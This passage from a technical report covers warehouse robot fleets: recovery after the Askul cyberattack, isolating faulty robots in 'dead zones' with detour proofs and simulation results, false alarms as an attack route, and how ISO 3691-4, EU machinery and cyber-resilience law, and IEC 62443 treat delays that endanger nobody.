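Trend Micro distinguishes three levels of preparation and places Askul at the lowest, where the backup is connected to the working systems. At the next level, a company also keeps a copy disconnected from the network. At the highest, it has a recovery procedure that it knows it can carry out.

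Stock records are also hard to restore, because goods keep moving after the last backup. If a warehouse makes 2,000 stock movements an hour and its offline copy is 12 hours old, the restored WMS will be missing 24,000 movements. Robots would then fetch shelves that no longer hold the listed goods. Manual shipping during the outage would make the records less accurate still. Staff would have to count the affected shelves or reconstruct the movements from a log stored elsewhere. Making offline copies more often would reduce this work, but would also mean connecting the backup to the network more often.

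A backup may also contain whatever the intruder left behind. At Askul, any backup of the system software made after 5 June could have included it. It is safer to reinstall the software from a clean source and restore only the stock data from the latest backup. Robot maps and fleet manager settings should change much less often than stock data, so keeping a clean offline copy would probably take little effort.

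Askul has since begun strengthening its backups, recovery arrangements and intrusion detection, and has put a chief information security officer in charge, under the chief executive. Askul gives no figures in its annual report for how quickly it could now recover.

### Working by hand, and practising for it

Manual work can keep an automated warehouse partly open, but it rarely replaces the machines. Suppose robots help a site ship 6,000 order lines an hour, and a person can pick 50 by hand. The site would need 120 pickers to keep up. With 30, it could ship a quarter of its normal volume. It would therefore have to decide in advance which customers and products to prioritize, and keep those products where people can reach them. Askul's initial range of 500 products suggests that starting with a short list is realistic.

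Workers also need a recent list of stock locations that they can read without the WMS. Some robots may still be able to work if the fleet manager is uninfected, can run without the data centre, and accepts jobs that staff enter on site. A buyer could ask the supplier to demonstrate the robots carrying out such jobs with the WMS disconnected.

The evidence for recovery drills is weaker than that for offline backups. Trend Micro recommends practising for cyberattacks as companies practise for fires, and Kaspersky recommends full-scale exercises that include an insider with a valid login. Neither gives figures on how much time this saves. An expert in the MIT study pointed out that drills also interrupt work.

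A smaller drill would cause less disruption. Staff could restore the WMS from the offline copy onto spare computers, check a sample of shelves against the restored records, and run a few robots in one closed area overnight. They should time each step and repeat the drill after any major software change. If restoration takes four days but the site has enough staff and printed lists for only one day of manual work, the operator knows to close that three-day gap first.

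## Closing off part of the floor instead of stopping the whole fleet

The attack on Askul apparently idled much of the company's automation by cutting it off from orders. A single broken robot can also stop a whole fleet if the other robots have to wait for it. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) propose closing off only the affected part of the floor, which they call a dead zone, while the rest of the fleet keeps working. They designed the method for AGVs with centrally planned paths and tested it only in simulation.

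### How one stopped robot halts the others

In some fleets, each robot reserves its whole route before it sets off. The fleet manager fixes the order in which robots cross each section of floor, and keeping to that order prevents deadlocks even when some robots run late. Lienert, Stigler and Fottner explain in *Failure-Handling Strategies for Mobile Robots in Automated Warehouses* how this rule can let one breakdown hold up other robots. Suppose robot A breaks down in an aisle, and robot B is due to cross a junction further along after A. B waits at the empty junction because A hasn't crossed it yet, robot C waits behind B, and in the worst case every robot stops.

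One study compared four responses to a robot breakdown in a simulated warehouse with 336 storage locations and 4 to 60 robots. Each robot was operational 99% of the time, and repairs took three minutes on average. Pausing the whole fleet until the broken robot was repaired gave the lowest throughput, which peaked at 20 robots and fell as more were added. Ignoring the fault and letting queues build up was only slightly better. Stopping every robot and recalculating all routes did much better, and rerouting only the robots due to pass the broken one did best.

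Pausing every robot whenever one breaks down works badly in a large fleet. If each robot is broken 1% of the time and breakdowns are independent, at least one of 20 robots is broken about 18% of the time, and at least one of 60 about 45% of the time. A 60-robot site that followed this rule would stand still for almost half the day. The rule would also help an attacker, who could waste up to three hours of robot time by holding up one robot in a fleet of 60 for three minutes.

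An emergency stop can spread a local fault even faster. Ogorelysheva and colleagues note that a fallen object or a faulty robot can trigger a halt of the entire system, however few vehicles it affects. *Mitigating Emergency Stop Collisions in AGV Fleets in Case of Control Failure* (Ogorelysheva, 2024) warns that vehicles may also collide, because an emergency stop typically shuts down a vehicle's control system immediately and some types of AGV then move uncontrollably. One remedy the paper compares lets vehicles follow their planned paths until the next moment when they can all stop without colliding.

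*A Proposal for Future Research Agenda on Automated Disruption Management* (Olaizola-Arregui, Mediavilla and Onieva, 2025) reports that many organisations still deal with disruptions only after they happen. Its review of 26 papers on logistics inside warehouses and factories found very few tests in real workplaces and little research on several disruptions at once. The lack of research on simultaneous disruptions matters for security because an attacker can cause several at once, which rarely happens by accident.

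Some companies already close part of the floor. *Method for Handling Malfunctioning Vehicles on a Rail System* (2019), a patent application, covers vehicles that run on rails above stacks of containers. According to the application, staff need a complete shutdown to reach a faulty vehicle safely, which is expensive on a site with more than 500 vehicles. The proposed control system would instead set up a "shutdown zone" extending at least one cell, preferably two, from the faulty vehicle. Working vehicles would drive around the zone or park along its edge as a barrier.

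At one Californian Amazon site, 25 to 30 people on a shift wear vests that make robots slow down or change route around them, so the protected area moves with the worker. The Engineer's *Inside Amazon's technology test bed* describes the earlier method, in which staff had to plot their path on a tablet before entering the robots' enclosure.

### What a dead zone has to do

Ogorelysheva and colleagues define a dead zone as a rectangle of grid cells together with the time at which the system announces it. It has to meet three requirements:

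- **Isolation:** working robots stay out, and any robot already inside remains there.
- **Continued work:** robots outside carry on with their jobs.
- **No collisions:** robots outside the zone do not hit one another, including those that change their routes because of it.

The isolation rule applies even to a robot in the zone that seems to work normally, because the fault may not yet be understood and letting that robot out could put an uncontrolled vehicle among the others. The patent application is less strict and allows the control system to drive other vehicles out of the zone. For security, the strict rule seems better, since a compromised robot may appear to work normally.

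When the system announces a zone, robots whose remaining routes do not cross it continue as planned. In the simplest response, called basic handling, the other robots also follow their planned routes but stop in the first cell they reach inside the zone. Because no robot outside the zone leaves its original path, the original plan still prevents collisions there.

The guarantee covers only robots outside the zone, so two robots that enter through the same cell could collide inside. A safety-rated scanner would probably stop the second robot just short of the first, but the second robot could then be outside the zone and in the way of others. Basic handling would also be a bad choice if the zone contained a fire, a chemical spill or a technician. Stopping at the edge would be safer for a technician, but the fleet manager would then have to plan around the stopped robots.

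### The detour and its delay

The other strategy sends robots around the zone. A robot follows its route to the ring of cells surrounding the zone, drives counterclockwise along the ring without stopping, and rejoins its route on the other side. Its delay in time steps is

δ = n − (t_out − t_in) − 1

where n is the number of ring cells it uses, including the ones where it joins and leaves. In the original plan, t_in is the time it reaches the ring and t_out is the time it leaves for good. The 1 is there because a path of n cells takes n − 1 steps.

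A zone of 2 by 2 cells is surrounded by a ring of 12 cells. Driving straight through the zone, a robot would take three steps from one side of the ring to the other, two of them into zone cells. If it would have crossed near one edge of the zone, the short way round uses 6 ring cells, including the one it starts from, and adds 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 time steps. The long way uses 8 cells and adds 8 − 3 − 1 = 4.

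A robot cannot choose its direction around the zone, because two robots going opposite ways could meet head-on in a ring one cell wide. Every robot drives counterclockwise, turning right at the zone and keeping it on the left, so a robot near the right-hand edge goes the short way and one near the left-hand edge goes the long way. Of these, a robot that planned to enter near the left-hand edge and immediately turn left is delayed most. It has to use 11 ring cells instead of making a two-step journey and loses 8 time steps, while the clockwise route would have caused no delay.

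The delay can also be negative. A robot may arrive early if its original route included detours or waits before leaving the ring. This affects safety because the robot may reach a cell before another robot has left it.

### Why detouring robots do not collide

The proof first bounds the distance between a detouring robot and where the original plan would have put it at that moment. Let P be the number of cells in the ring. After m steps on the ring, the robot could return to its entry point in P − m more steps, so it is at most P − m cells from that point. The original plan could have taken it at most m cells from the same point, so the two positions are at most P cells apart. After leaving the ring, the robot follows its original route δ steps early or late, and the method allows a detour only if δ is at most P in either direction.

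Two detouring robots can therefore close the gap between them by at most 2P cells. If the original plan always keeps robots at least

d = 2P + 1

cells apart, at least one cell of separation remains and they never share a cell. They could still be in neighbouring cells and try to swap places, so the proof also compares their arrival times. Even if one robot is as late as the rule permits and the other as early, the second arrives at least one time step too late for a swap.

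For a 2 by 2 zone, d is 25 cells. If each cell were one metre wide, robots would have to stay 25 metres apart everywhere on the floor at all times, because nobody knows in advance where a zone will appear.

A robot drives into the zone and stops if a detour would change its arrival time by more than the limit, or if it is too close to the zone to turn away. In the simulations, one cell was enough distance to turn, because messages arrived instantly and robots needed no time to brake. The AMR in the earlier braking example needs 1.1 metres to stop, and a one-second delay would add 1.5 metres. With one-metre cells, it would need at least three cells to turn away, so more robots would end up in the zone.

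### What the simulations found

Ogorelysheva and colleagues simulated a floor of 50 by 50 cells, where robots carried loads between cells on the border. The maximum number of robots ranged from 5 to 25. Each run lasted 1,000 time steps, and between steps 166 and 333, one zone of one to nine cells appeared across the route of at least one robot. They ran each combination of settings 30 times. They tested detours with the proven separation and with smaller separations that the proof does not cover.

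The table gives the approximate results for a maximum of 15 robots. Where an entry has two figures, the first is for a zone of one cell and the second for a zone of 3 by 3 cells.

| Response | Separation in cells | Jobs finished | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | None required | 50, 50 | 175 |
| Basic handling | None required | 210, 210 | 10 to 16 |
| Detour, proven separation | 17, 33 | 74, 38 | Almost none |
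| Detour, reduced separation | 9, 17 | 120, 75 | Almost none |
| Detour, smallest separation | 4, 8 | 160, 125 | Almost none |

The emergency stop did worst largely because the fleet never restarts in these runs. It stops about a quarter of the way through, so it finishes about a quarter of its jobs. A real site would restart after minutes or hours, so the comparison shows only that a permanent stop leaves most jobs unfinished.

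Lost robot time is a fairer basis for comparison. Stopping N robots for S minutes loses N · S robot-minutes, while closing a zone that traps k robots for T minutes loses k · T. Basic handling typically trapped one or two robots. If a closure traps two robots from a fleet of 60 for an hour, it loses 120 robot-minutes, the same as stopping the whole fleet for two minutes. Closing the zone therefore loses less robot time than any longer full stop, as long as it does not cause much congestion.

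The last column makes the detours look better than they are, because "Jobs lost" counts only jobs that a trapped or stopped robot failed to complete. It leaves out jobs that never began because robots were waiting at the border for enough space. With the proven separation, only about five of the 15 robots could drive at once when the zone was one cell, and two or three when it was 3 by 3 cells.

The emergency stop's finished and lost jobs add up to about 225, which suggests how many an undisturbed fleet would complete. With the proven detour, the fleet completed 74, about two-thirds fewer, and most of that loss occurs even if no zone ever appears. A site that used ordinary emergency stops and restarted afterwards would complete more jobs unless it was stopped for more than two-thirds of the time. Ogorelysheva and colleagues recommend detours where preserving robots matters most, such as remote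 facilities where replacements are scarce, but few warehouses fit that description.

Smaller separations recovered much of the lost work, but the smallest led to collisions in 3% of runs with 25 robots (one in 30). The intermediate separation produced no collisions in 270 runs across the two sets of experiments, though a true rate of about one collision in 90 runs would still be consistent with this result. Tests on larger floors, with up to 100 robots and zones of 5 by 5 cells, showed no new trends.

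### Where there is no room for a detour

A detour around a dead zone needs an open ring around it, which the proof assumes but warehouse aisles often lack. On the simulated warehouse floor in *Late Autumn* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve route-planning software, 470 of the 691 free cells lie in corridors one cell wide. A dead zone in any of these cells blocks the corridor and may trap the robots beyond it.

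In the warehouse that Lienert and colleagues simulated, an unloaded robot can drive under stored shelves, but one carrying a shelf has to stay in the aisles. A fleet manager might therefore be able to route empty robots around a closed area while loaded ones wait. Ogorelysheva and colleagues leave narrow corridors, people and forklifts to later work, and their proof doesn't cover cases where people or forklifts block the ring or force a robot to wait on it.

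In most aisles, rerouting robots well before they reach the closed section seems more practical than sending them around its edge. AMRs that plan their own routes could do this if the fleet manager marked the section as impassable in every cost map. But the collision proof would not apply to their new routes, so they would have to rely on their usual traffic control and safety-rated scanners.

### False alarms as a means of attack

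Ogorelysheva and colleagues consider faults, not attackers, so the risks described here are inferences from their model. Nobody appears to have tested them on a real fleet.

An attacker who can announce a dead zone can close a useful aisle without touching a robot. The attacker could do this by gaining access to the fleet manager, by controlling a robot that reports faults, or just by leaving a carton on the floor and calling the control room. The closure may outlast a false obstacle in a robot's cost map, which often expires within seconds. In the model by Ogorelysheva and colleagues, a dead zone has no end time, and they leave reopening it and returning the trapped robots to work to future research.

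Under basic handling, a false alarm also takes robots out of service, because every robot due to cross the zone drives in and stays. At the simulated rate of one or two robots per zone, five false alarms could trap 5 to 10 robots, and someone would have to check each one before releasing it.

The assumption that zones cover less than 1% of the floor offers little protection. On the simulated floor, 1% is 25 cells, but four zones of 2 by 2 cells could close four junctions while covering only 16. An operator should limit zones by what they cut off as well as by their area. The fleet manager can calculate in advance which shelves and packing stations would become unreachable if each section of floor closed. Sections that would isolate many of them should have a camera or a second way in.

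The proof also covers only one zone at a time. It applies to a later zone only if every robot affected by the earlier one has already reached its destination, and an attacker has no reason to wait for that. Ogorelysheva and colleagues expect that a robot could pass several zones safely if its total deviation stayed within P, but they have not proved it. If a second alarm arrives too early, the fleet manager should stop offering detours and use a response that does not depend on the proof, such as halting the robots near both zones.

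How many false zones stay closed depends on how quickly staff can check them. On average,

n = λ · W

where n is the number of closed zones, λ the number of alarms per hour and W the hours needed to inspect and reopen each one. Take a made-up fleet of 100 robots, each of which raises a false alarm by accident once every 200 hours. That makes one alarm every two hours, and if each takes 20 minutes to clear, a zone is closed only a sixth of the time. An attacker who raises an alarm every five minutes keeps four zones closed on average. Cutting the inspection time to five minutes, perhaps with a camera, would reduce that to one.

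Containment is also weaker against a compromised robot than against a broken one. The boundary exists only in software, so a compromised robot can drive out of the zone or make the fleet manager close the wrong area by reporting a false position. The operator still needs independent ways to stop and locate it. Parking other robots around it, as the patent application suggests for faulty vehicles, would work only if those robots were uncompromised.

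Even so, dead zones would probably reduce the harm from many false alarms, because a fault report that now stops the entire site would close only one section. Dead zones would not help against someone who presses a real emergency stop, which the site must keep anyway.

### Who should close and reopen the floor

Fleet software can increasingly close off part of the floor. VDA 5050 is a standard interface between fleet managers and mobile robots. Version 3.0.0, which the German automotive industry association VDA (2026) published in March, has a section on zones, which according to VDA can include restricted areas and one-way routes for robots that navigate freely. A restricted area with a one-way route around it would be much like a dead zone with a counterclockwise detour. A common format makes zones easier to deploy across brands, but it may also let an intruder who can send zone messages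 close areas to several brands of robot at once.

Closing an area should be easy, because the person who sees a spill or an injured colleague may be a temporary worker on their first day. Any worker, and any robot that detects a fault, should be able to trigger a short local halt. Keeping the area closed for longer could require confirmation from a source that the worker or robot that triggered the halt does not control, such as a supervisor, a camera on a separate network or another robot. If no confirmation arrives, the system should call someone to check the area, and should keep it closed until they have, since a missing camera image does not prove the floor is safe.

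Limiting the number of alarms from one source would slow an attacker down, but discarding the extra alarms would be dangerous, because a worker who presses a button six times may be in serious trouble. Once a robot, account or vest exceeds its limit, the fleet manager should still halt nearby robots and alert a supervisor, who can then withdraw that source's right to close other parts of the floor.

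Reopening an area needs stricter control than closing it, because a false reopening could send robots towards a technician kneeling beside a broken vehicle, whereas a false closure causes delay. Lienert and colleagues do not settle how to keep a corridor clear for a technician walking to a broken robot. One option they suggest is to reserve the technician's path with no end time, so that no robot can enter while the person is still inside. The same principle seems right for dead zones, which should not expire on a timer or be lifted by a remote login alone.

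In a practical arrangement, each person who enters would carry a physical key, and the system could not reopen the area until every key was returned. The last person out would confirm that the floor is clear, and a supervisor would approve the restart. This will be slow on a night shift with one supervisor at a large site, and staff will be tempted to leave their keys in the panel. Operators should measure how long the procedure takes in normal use and simplify it if people start to bypass it.

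The operator has to decide separately what to do with the robots inside a dead zone. *Detecting and Processing Anomalies in a Factory of the Future*, which uses AGV fleets as its main example, treats identifying an anomaly, limiting its effects and preventing it in future as separate tasks. A dead zone only limits the effects. Before a trapped robot returns to service, someone should find out whether it had a mechanical fault, a wrong position or altered software. If the cause is still unknown, the operator can reopen the aisle and keep the robot out of the fleet.

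## What safety standards and European law require

Most rules for driverless vehicles exist to prevent injury, so they apply only partly to interference that wastes time. Each rule can be tested against an example in which an attacker adds a false obstacle to a robot's cost map. The detour delays the robot by 18 seconds, about the average delay in Szvoren and colleagues' simulated warehouse. The robot's safety-rated scanner keeps working, and nobody is nearby.

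### The international standard for driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4:2023, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers both AMRs and AGVs (ISO, 2023). It requires a truck to detect a person in its path and stop in time to avoid injuring them. Testers check this with an upright cylinder 70 millimetres across and 400 millimetres high, which represents a leg, and another 200 millimetres across and 600 millimetres long, which lies on the floor to represent a body.

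The detection system also has to be reliable. The standard generally requires performance level d, which allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours of operation and one per million. Sixty robots that each work 5,000 hours a year run for 300,000 hours in total, so at the higher failure rate their detection systems would fail dangerously about once every three years, though a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment.

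This calculation covers random failures, not attacks. On older MiR robots, an intruder with a default password could disable the protective stop at any time. Changing the password would not have affected the performance level.

The standard also requires emergency stops that people can reach, and it covers the building as well as the truck. The path needs at least half a metre of free space on each side, up to a height of 2.1 metres, so that a person can step out of the way. Where there is less space, the site has to treat the area as a hazard zone with extra precautions such as lower speeds. The standard also requires a test of the system in the building where it will work. A pallet left beside a path can remove the required clearance without touching a robot, so the site needs to keep checking the clearance after that test.

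The ISO standard's stated scope does not mention deliberate attack, and its main requirements concern accidents and foreseeable misuse. The false obstacle in the example therefore appears to fall outside the standard. The robot still detects people, stops for them and keeps its distance from the racks. An attacker could send a robot down the wrong aisle at will even if it passed all these tests.

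### The American standard for mobile robots

The US standard R15.08, from the Association for Advancing Automation, has separate parts for different groups. Part 1, from 2020, is for companies that make mobile robots, and Part 2, from 2023, is for integrators, the firms that install robots and connect them to a site's other equipment. The committee planned a third part for users. ISO 3691-4 covers both the truck and the preparation of the site in one document. R15.08 also covers mobile robots that carry an arm, but not ordinary AGVs, which are covered by another American standard, B56.5.

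The division by role is useful for security because an integrator often chooses the network settings and passwords that the maker assumes somebody else will change. But R15.08 is a safety standard and was not written to address delays that endanger nobody. It is also voluntary, and the duty of US employers to protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm does not cover an 18-second detour.

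### What the Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike the two standards, it is binding, and manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine in the EU or put it into service there.

Some of these requirements are specific to autonomous mobile machines. Such a machine must work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people and other obstacles. Some machines need both. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a person sends it orders remotely. Its instructions must describe the areas where it is meant to travel and work. The general requirement for an emergency stop also applies, but the stop may only back up other protection.

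Two sections deal with interference. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires the manufacturer to:

- make sure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation;
- identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption;
- make the machine able to show, at any time, which software it needs to operate safely;
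- make the machine collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes its configuration.

A robot that reached the market in 2027 with a shared default password on its safety controller would probably break the second of these rules.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The Regulation does not define which attempts are foreseeable. Attacks through default passwords surely are, since suppliers have published advisories about them. It is less clear whether a manufacturer must expect someone to use a laser to remove a pedestrian from a lidar scan. Researchers have done this with road-vehicle lidars, but apparently not with safety-rated scanners. More attacks will presumably become foreseeable as researchers publish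 them, so a manufacturer would be wise to record which attacks it considered and why it ruled any out.

### Why a harmless delay mostly escapes it

The term "hazardous situation" probably excludes a false obstacle that only delays a robot, because the delay does not injure anyone. The European Union defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", and a requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists. The Regulation's preamble also limits the measures against malicious third parties to those that protect the product's safety.

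The cost map is also unlikely to count as safety-critical data in a robot whose scanner works independently of route planning. So the more fully an engineer separates the safety functions from the planner, the less of the planner the Regulation requires the manufacturer to protect. If the robot instead used its position on the map to decide when to shrink its protective zone, a false position could endanger someone, and the manufacturer would have to protect the localisation data too.

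The duty to collect evidence might still help an operator who suspects interference. Its last sentence covers any intervention in the installed software, not just safety software. If that sentence is read literally, a robot would have to record the installation of the malicious program that wrote the false obstacle. A manufacturer could reply that the sentence belongs to a safety law and covers only software that affects safety. Even on the literal reading, an attacker who alters messages on their way to the cost map changes no software, so there may be nothing to record.

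Manufacturers must enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload, but its only permitted use is to show an authority that the machine complies. An operator that wants such a log for its own investigations should ask for access in the purchase contract.

A robot can comply with the Regulation and still be vulnerable to an attack that stops it. A lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and stopping is usually the simplest way to ensure that. Some autonomous machines have a supervisory function, which lets a person watch the machine remotely and stop or restart it. These machines must not be able to operate while that function is inactive, so someone who blocks the supervisor's connection might halt every robot on the site.

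### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers losses that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. The Act defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption, so a risk counts even if it endangers nobody. It applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* list machinery as an example.

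Its first annex requires manufacturers to assess the risks and design the product accordingly. The product must reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. It must protect its essential functions against attacks that would make them unavailable. It must also protect data, commands and programs from changes the user has not authorised. This last requirement covers the example, because a false obstacle that an intruder writes into the cost map is an unauthorised change to data. The measures have to suit the risk, so the rule does not guarantee that every such attack will fail, and a manufacturer could reasonably spend more on protecting the motion commands than on preventing an 18-second detour.

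The rule fits less well when the attacker doesn't tamper with the robot's data. If a laser or mirror creates the false obstacle, the robot accurately records what its sensor received, and lawyers could argue over whether a sensor that accepts such light is flawed. Detecting a real carton in the aisle is surely not a product flaw.

Manufacturers must also supply security updates free of charge, unless the product is made to order for a business customer who has agreed to other terms. The free-update rule should settle complaints like the one Alias Robotics made in 2020, that customers had to pay for MiR's updates. Users must be able to postpone automatic updates, for example during a warehouse's busiest week. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. A robot that works for more than ten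 years should therefore get more than the minimum support, and a buyer can check the end date before ordering.

According to the *FAQs on the CRA*, the Act also covers remote data processing that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A fleet manager that the robot maker runs in the cloud would probably qualify. A WMS that another company rents out as an online service would not qualify unless the robot maker were responsible for it, even though an attack on the WMS can idle the whole fleet.

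### Reporting exploited flaws

Reporting is the first of the Act's duties to apply to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a robot maker that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers send the reports to a national response team through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

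The reporting duty depends on what the manufacturer knows. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws. If the operator never notices an 18-second delay, the manufacturer has nothing to report, and an operator who does notice has no duty under the Act to tell the manufacturer. The reporting duty would not have applied to the two MiR flaws with 2025 numbers, because CISA's assessments record no exploitation of either. The separate rules on handling and disclosing flaws would apply to them, but only from December 2027.

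### Three batches of the same robot

The Act's other duties for manufacturers take effect on 11 December 2027. Both laws apply based on when a manufacturer first supplies each individual robot in the EU, not when it designed the model. A site that buys identical robots on three dates could therefore have different legal protection for each batch.

| First supplied in the EU | Machinery law | Cyber Resilience Act |
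|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Machinery Directive | Reporting only |
| June 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Reporting only |
| January 2028 | Machinery Regulation | All duties |

A robot in the first two groups comes under the rest of the Act only after a substantial modification made from 11 December 2027. According to the *FAQs on the CRA*, an update that fixes a crash in a smart television is not a substantial modification, but one that lets the television control other devices in the home is. By analogy, a patch for a robot's planner would not bring the robot under the rest of the Act, but an update that let it control other machines might. Addleshaw Goddard note that the reporting duty covers even robots that the manufacturer no longer supports.

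A company that builds robots only for its own warehouses counts as a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, which expressly covers machines made for the maker's own use. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, because the company has not placed the robots on the market. The robots must therefore be safe against foreseeable attacks, but neither law requires the company to protect them against attacks that cause delays without endangering anyone. The company still has a strong commercial reason to do so, because the delays would disrupt its own operations.

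### IEC 62443 and the site's network

Both EU laws concern products, but a secure robot can still be connected to an open network. IEC 62443, a series of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how industrial control systems are built, installed and run. Different parts address the product supplier, the service provider that integrates or maintains the system, and the operator, which the series calls the asset owner.

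The method starts by dividing the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the connections between them. Robots and their fleet manager might form one zone, the WMS a second and the office computers a third. The operator then assesses what an attack on each zone could cost and sets a target on a scale of security levels:

| Level | Protection against |
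|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and high motivation |

An attacker who alters a cost map, knows the floor plan and picks the worst moment probably belongs at level 3.

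A zone gets separate levels for seven subjects, including the identification of users, the integrity of the system, the restriction of data flows and the availability of resources. A single average could hide a weak result. For example, a fleet zone might have a target of 3 for integrity and 2 for everything else. If the mapping program accepts unsigned scans, the robots might achieve only 1 on integrity but 3 on the other six subjects. Their average would be about 2.7, above the average target of 2.1, but the zone would still fail on integrity, which is the subject that covers protection against false obstacles.

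The series also distinguishes the level a product can achieve from the level a site has achieved. A supplier might sell a robot that is capable of level 3 but arrives with message signing turned off. If the integrator leaves it off to avoid delays, the product certificate is still correct, but the warehouse does not have that protection. An operator should therefore ask for test results from the installed system as well as the certificate.

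The IEC 62443 series can cover interference that delays robots without injuring anyone, because the operator decides which losses count. If late deliveries cost a site money, the operator can include them in the risk assessment and protect the data that routes depend on. But the series is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and an operator who counts only injuries would miss these delays, as the safety standards do.

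### Who answers for a harmless delay

| Rule | Does it reach the 18-second delay? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 and R15.08 | No, as long as nobody is at risk | Nobody, for this delay |
| Machinery Regulation | Probably not, apart from a possible record of altered software | Manufacturer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if the attacker got in through the product's software or data | Manufacturer |
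| IEC 62443 | Yes, if the site adopts it and counts delay as a loss | Operator, integrator and supplier, each for its own part |

An integrator can legally become a manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation treats machines that are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" as a single machine. A firm that combines one company's robots with another's conveyors and fleet management software, and supplies the result under its own name, would probably have to assess the risks of the whole installation, including whether a false message from one part could make another part dangerous.

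An operator can take on the same duties by making a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation defines this as a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. An operator that moved robots from a fenced area onto an open floor, and had to add scanners and rewire the safety controls, might well meet this definition, but one that only changed how much weight a route planner gives to crowded aisles would not.

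Operators otherwise have few direct duties under these laws, but other laws require employers to keep work equipment safe. The EU's NIS2 Directive also requires many medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including postal services and food wholesaling, to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. One 18-second delay would not count as significant, but a month of them across a fleet might. A warehouse outside those sectors may have no legal duty to prevent such delays.

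The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. The *FAQs on the CRA* note that courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when they judge whether a product is defective. But the directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury and damage to private property, so a warehouse operator could not use it to recover the cost of late deliveries and would have to rely on its contracts. A useful contract would state who changes default passwords, how quickly the supplier must fix a flaw, who keeps the logs and who pays for lost working time. Without such terms, the manufacturer and the integrator can each plausibly blame the other, and both can blame the operator for leaving a network port open.

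### Late standards and the cost of complying

A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a harmonised standard, the manufacturer has to work out and defend its own interpretation of the requirements. The Commission's *Standardisation request MR annexes* give a deadline of 20 January 2026 for priority standards on automation systems and a later deadline of 20 January 2034.

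The planned standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, was late. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports industry's concern that the delay leaves manufacturers too little time before January 2027. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology, until harmonised standards are available. Most older safety standards should cause less trouble. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), from the construction equipment makers' association, reports that the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of them from the old directive.

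The lack of a standard on corruption may matter more for the scanner than for the robot. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) list devices that detect people among the safety components covered by both laws. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer may certify such a device itself only if harmonised standards or official specifications cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Scanner makers could therefore face extra cost and delay until the standard exists, but their customers would get an outside check on the component that protects people.

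CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asks the Commission to postpone the section on corruption, and the logging rule in section 1.2.1, until 11 December 2027. CECIMO represents machine tool makers, and other industry groups also signed the paper. They argue that manufacturers would otherwise face two rounds of compliance less than eleven months apart. They also complain that nobody has told manufacturers what authorities expect from the log, and predict that safety levels will differ between countries as a result.

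The paper estimates the cost at more than €1 million per platform, a basic machine design shared by several models. The items it lists total €1.33 million, including €1.2 million to pay six people for two years. That comes to €1,330 per robot if spread over 1,000 robots but €13,300 if spread over 100, so a small manufacturer would be much worse off. The paper puts the extra cost of duplicated work at €5 million for some companies, but it also says 70% of these costs are unavoidable. If that is right, postponement could save them at most €1.5 million. The figures are members' own estimates in support of a request, and none is specific to AMRs.

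One reasonable argument against postponement is that robots supplied between January and December 2027 would have escaped both the rule on corruption and most of the Cyber Resilience Act, and many of them will still be at work in the late 2030s. Another is that the work of complying with the two laws overlaps. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers covered by both must comply with both, but meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can make parts of the Machinery Regulation easier to meet. The original date appears to stand, as RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a webinar notice from the Swedish research institute, lists stricter cybersecurity requirements among those that apply from 20 January 2027.

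According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The requirements cover AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people. They would not cover an ordinary A* route planner, so the change does not affect the false obstacle case.

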